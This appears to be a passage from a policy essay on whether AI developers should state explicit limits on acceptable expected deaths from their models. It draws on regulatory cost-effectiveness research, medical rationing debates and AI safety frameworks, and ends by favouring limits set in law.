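If nobody calculates what a safeguard achieves, a company can spend heavily on one danger and neglect another that would be cheaper to reduce. The best-known evidence that whole countries do this is *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (Tengs et al., 1995), which collected cost estimates for 587 ways of preventing early deaths in the United States, from vaccinations to controls on arsenic. Some measures saved more money than they cost, while others cost over $10 billion for each year of life saved.

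The median cost was $42,000 per year of life saved. It was $19,000 for medical measures, $48,000 for preventing injuries, and $2.8 million for controlling toxic substances. At those medians, the money spent to save one year of life by controlling toxic substances would have saved about 147 years through medical measures.

A follow-up study used 185 of these measures to argue that the country could save 60,200 more lives a year by moving money to the cheaper ones. John Graham, who supervised the research and later ran the White House office that reviews regulations, called the existing pattern of spending "statistical murder". Heinzerling (2002), in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform*, objected that much of this money had never been spent. Nine of the ten most expensive measures were toxin controls, and no agency had put any of them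 into effect. Nobody had proposed the most expensive one, a control on chloroform from paper mills at $99 billion per year of life saved. Of the 90 environmental measures in the follow-up study, the Environmental Protection Agency had carried out only 11. Tengs answered that firms might have adopted some of the others voluntarily, which Heinzerling found implausible at such prices.

Heinzerling's objection also limits what the 1995 figures can show about hidden prices. Much like Kestrel's developer, an agency that passes up a measure costing $99 billion per year of life shows only that it values a year of life at less than that. Proving inconsistency would require finding a measure that the government adopted and another, cheaper per year of life, that it refused. The spread in the figures is still a good reason to compare costs, since nobody would notice such a pair otherwise.

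Analysts who state the value they place on a life can still disagree widely. Vaupel (1981) reviewed 35 policy analyses, 24 of which explicitly put a dollar value on lives, and found single values ranging from $55,000 to $7 million. But Vaupel could compare these values because the analysts had stated them. The US departments of transportation and health now publish values of $14.2 million and $14.1 million. Shared data and similar methods probably did more than publication to bring these values close together.

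AI developers have a further problem with consistency because they mostly judge risks one at a time. Ziosi and colleagues found that safety frameworks often don't explain how to combine risks. A developer might separately tolerate one expected death a year from cyberattacks, one from biological weapons and one from models that escape control, without anyone deciding whether a total of three is too many.

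Critics can also dispute a stated number. If Heron's developer published its reasoning, a terrorism expert could reply that its estimate of 20 groups is far too low. SaferAI points to nuclear power, where early estimates of accident risk were poor, but making them forced experts to publish their methods, face outside criticism and work with regulators to improve the estimates. AI developers would probably improve their estimates more slowly, because nuclear engineers could check their figures against pump and valve failures, which were fairly common, while an estimate of how many groups will attempt a mass killing may go uncorrected for years.

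A stated number makes it easier to see when a standard weakens. If a company changes its limit from 1 in 100,000 a year to 1 in 10,000, anyone can tell that it now accepts ten times the risk. Outsiders had much more trouble deciding whether xAI had weakened or corrected its capability thresholds. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* warns that without a defined tolerance, risk can keep rising as models become too capable for their safeguards. A company could still quietly relax its standard by lowering its risk estimates instead of raising its limit, so it would also have to publish how it makes those estimates.

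### False precision, bent estimates and duties

Ziosi and colleagues warn that a single score can conceal uncertainty and give a false sense of precision, particularly when people use it to compare different kinds of danger or to allocate money. Advocates of consistency have those uses in mind. If Kestrel's developer announced "one expected death a year", readers would not learn that the true figure might be ten times higher or lower, but they would learn even less from "very low risk". The objection is a good reason to publish estimates as ranges, but it doesn't apply to limits.

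A more serious problem is that developers would be tempted to understate their estimates. With a limit of one expected death a year, Kestrel's developer would have a motive to conclude that 0.1 is the better estimate. But capability tests are open to the same abuse, because testers who don't try hard enough can miss what a model can do. SaferAI also thinks developers' unstated estimates are probably too low already, because the companies are racing each other. A published limit would give developers a stronger motive to cheat, but it would also give outsiders a better chance of catching them. It would do more good than harm only if independent experts could see the evidence behind the estimates.

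Some philosophers and lawyers reject the calculation itself because they think safety is a duty. Keating (2018), in *Is Cost-Benefit Analysis the Only Game in Town?*, describes physical safety as a strong candidate for the list of things that people owe each other because they need them for a decent and independent life. Safety would then take priority over efficiency, and society would secure it as far as feasible. On this view, Kestrel's developer should pay the $200 million if it can do so and stay in business, without asking what avoiding an expected death is worth.

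*Efficient Ethical Principles for Making Fatal Choices* (2021) gives the usual reply that nobody can commit unlimited money to safety, because resources are limited. That is true, but it doesn't answer someone who asks only for what is feasible. Keating's rule could settle whether to add the safeguard without a price per life, but not whether to release Kestrel afterwards, because the safeguard would still leave between 0.05 and 5 expected deaths a year. For the release decision, someone who regards safety as a duty might prefer a risk threshold to a price, since a threshold limits the danger however profitable the model is.

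### *Tragic Choices*

Calabresi also helped supply an argument for leaving such choices unstated. *Tragic Choices* (1978), which he wrote with the legal scholar Philip Bobbitt, examines how societies distribute things too scarce to save everyone who needs them. A society that openly decides who gets a kidney machine also declares whom it will leave to die, which undermines its belief that life is beyond price. Societies therefore sometimes protect the belief by leaving the choice unstated, or by giving it to a body that doesn't explain its decisions, such as a jury. According to the Kirkus review of the book, it finds that each method eventually becomes untenable, so societies move from one to another. Syrett, a legal scholar, uses the argument to explain why open rationing of health care tends to be unstable.

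Most of the book's examples are medical, but Michaelson's *Rethinking Regulatory Reform* applies the idea to safety regulation, where the state has to decide how many lives to give up for benefits that may be worth less than life.

*Moral Principles and Legal Practice* (Francis, 2002) describes an example from the legal scholar David Orentlicher. Doctors may refuse life-sustaining treatment as "futile", which implies that it would not work, when the real reason is that resources are scarce. Orentlicher thinks society may be justified in disguising its reasons this way when moral values conflict deeply. A capability threshold can similarly disguise a judgment about acceptable risk. "The model did not reach the threshold" sounds like a laboratory result, although somebody had to decide how much danger was acceptable before setting the threshold.

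Oregon's experience gives the argument some support. The state refused to pay for a bone marrow transplant for a boy named Coby, who died that year. After heavy criticism, John Kitzhaber, a former emergency doctor who led the state senate, led Oregon's work on an explicit plan for rationing care. The first priority list caused public outrage, as *Resource allocation in the Covid-19 health crisis* notes. The Health Care Blog's *a brief history of the r word* (2009) quotes Kitzhaber and his staff complaining that their detractors "delight in comparing the Oregon plan to a perfect world".

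However, the refusal to treat Coby caused an outcry before any list existed. In both cases people could picture a particular patient. The ethicist Albert Jonsen called the impulse to save such a patient the "rule of rescue" in 1986, after noticing that officials accepted efficiency arguments about treatments that improve life but not about those that save a life in immediate danger. Nobody can identify Kestrel's possible victims when its developer sets a threshold. British and American regulators have published figures for risks to unidentified people for decades, and there is no obvious sign that either country values life less as a result.

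Defenders of unstated rationing also rely on safeguards that AI developers mostly lack. Mechanic argues in *Professional Judgment and the Rationing of Medical Care* that doctors should make many rationing decisions within fixed budgets, because no one writing central rules can anticipate every patient's needs. He would hold doctors accountable through grievance procedures, review by other doctors and the threat of malpractice suits. People whom an attacker might kill with Kestrel's help can't file a grievance before its release, and the company that judges whether to release it profits from doing so.

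OHE's *Our Certain Fate* summarizes a different defence from the health economist Joanna Coast, who suggests that people may be more satisfied with vagueness than with harsh explicitness. The ethicist Len Doyal replies that hiding the criteria may make clinicians' lives easier but doesn't serve patients or taxpayers. Coast may well be right about satisfaction, since the reaction to Anthropic's draft bill suggests that many people would rather not see a number of deaths in an AI company's documents. But silence also leaves a company free to release what it likes, and outsiders can't tell whether the company cares more about that freedom or about sparing the public. *Tragic Choices* is a better argument for taking the decision away from the company than for letting the company decide in private.

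### Middle courses

A developer could share its figures with a regulator in confidence. The regulator would then see Kestrel's range of 0.1 to 10 expected deaths and the safeguard its developer had turned down, and could compare them with competitors' figures. This would bring most of the gains in consistency and some of the scrutiny. But a regulator that reads "up to 10 expected deaths a year" and doesn't object has accepted the figure too, so the government would also be withholding an accepted figure from the public. Documents also leak, as Anthropic's draft did, and a leaked figure would probably cause more anger than one the company had published and explained. A legal safe harbour could keep the figure out of court, but it wouldn't prevent press coverage.

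Ranges avoid false precision, and the European Union's Code of Practice already allows them. Ziosi and colleagues report that the code accepts a word such as "moderate", a pairing such as "probability: unlikely" with "impact: high", or a range of probabilities with a range of damage in euros. None of these examples is stated in deaths. A range also needs a rule for which end counts. Under a limit of one expected death a year, Kestrel passes at the low end and fails at the high end. If the high end counts, the developer benefits from research that narrows the range, but also from claiming more certainty than it has.

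*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* suggests describing the harm in words for now and putting a number only on its probability. Its example is a limit of 10% a year on the chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. This would probably offend fewer people than a number of deaths, but it isn't a strict limit. If the chance were 10% every year, the probability of at least one such attack in ten years would be

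1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

"Damage" could also mean anything from a broken pump to a month without electricity, so the developer would have to describe the scenario in much more detail.

The public could help choose the limit. *Hidden bedside rationing in the Netherlands*, a survey of hospital doctors, recommends a wider debate about rationing and points to a panel where Dutch citizens from various backgrounds considered the criteria for limiting care. A similar panel on AI could spend several days studying a case like Kestrel, including the range of estimates and the cost of the safeguard. Its answers would probably be more coherent than those in the Australian survey, where many respondents wanted AI to be as safe as flying and may also have accepted a 1% risk of catastrophe. Some members might refuse to name a number, and the panel could report that as a finding.

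People can agree on a limit without trusting whoever applies it. In *Rationing cancer treatment*, a Norwegian study, all the participants endorsed explicit criteria for setting priorities, but they distrusted the centralized process that made the decisions. A panel on AI would therefore need some say over both the limit and how regulators check companies' estimates.

The law could also set the figure. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* considers this the proper arrangement in principle, provided the process is democratic. A company would then only have to show that it complied, not announce how many deaths it found tolerable. A legislature can also limit the total risk, which no single company can do. If it would tolerate a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of an attack made possible by AI, it could allow ten developers about 1 in 100,000 each. A limit on deaths should also need revising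 less often than a list of dangerous abilities, since it doesn't depend on what the latest models can do.

Setting the limit by law seems the best of these five options, especially if combined with parts of the others. A panel could advise on the limit, developers could give the regulator their risk estimates as ranges in confidence, and the regulator could apply the limit to the high end of each range and publish its conclusions. The regulator would still rely on companies for much of its evidence, so it would need the power to inspect their models and staff who can make their own estimates. Legislators may be as reluctant as companies to write down an acceptable chance of mass death. California's legislators put a number of casualties into law but left developers to decide the probability.
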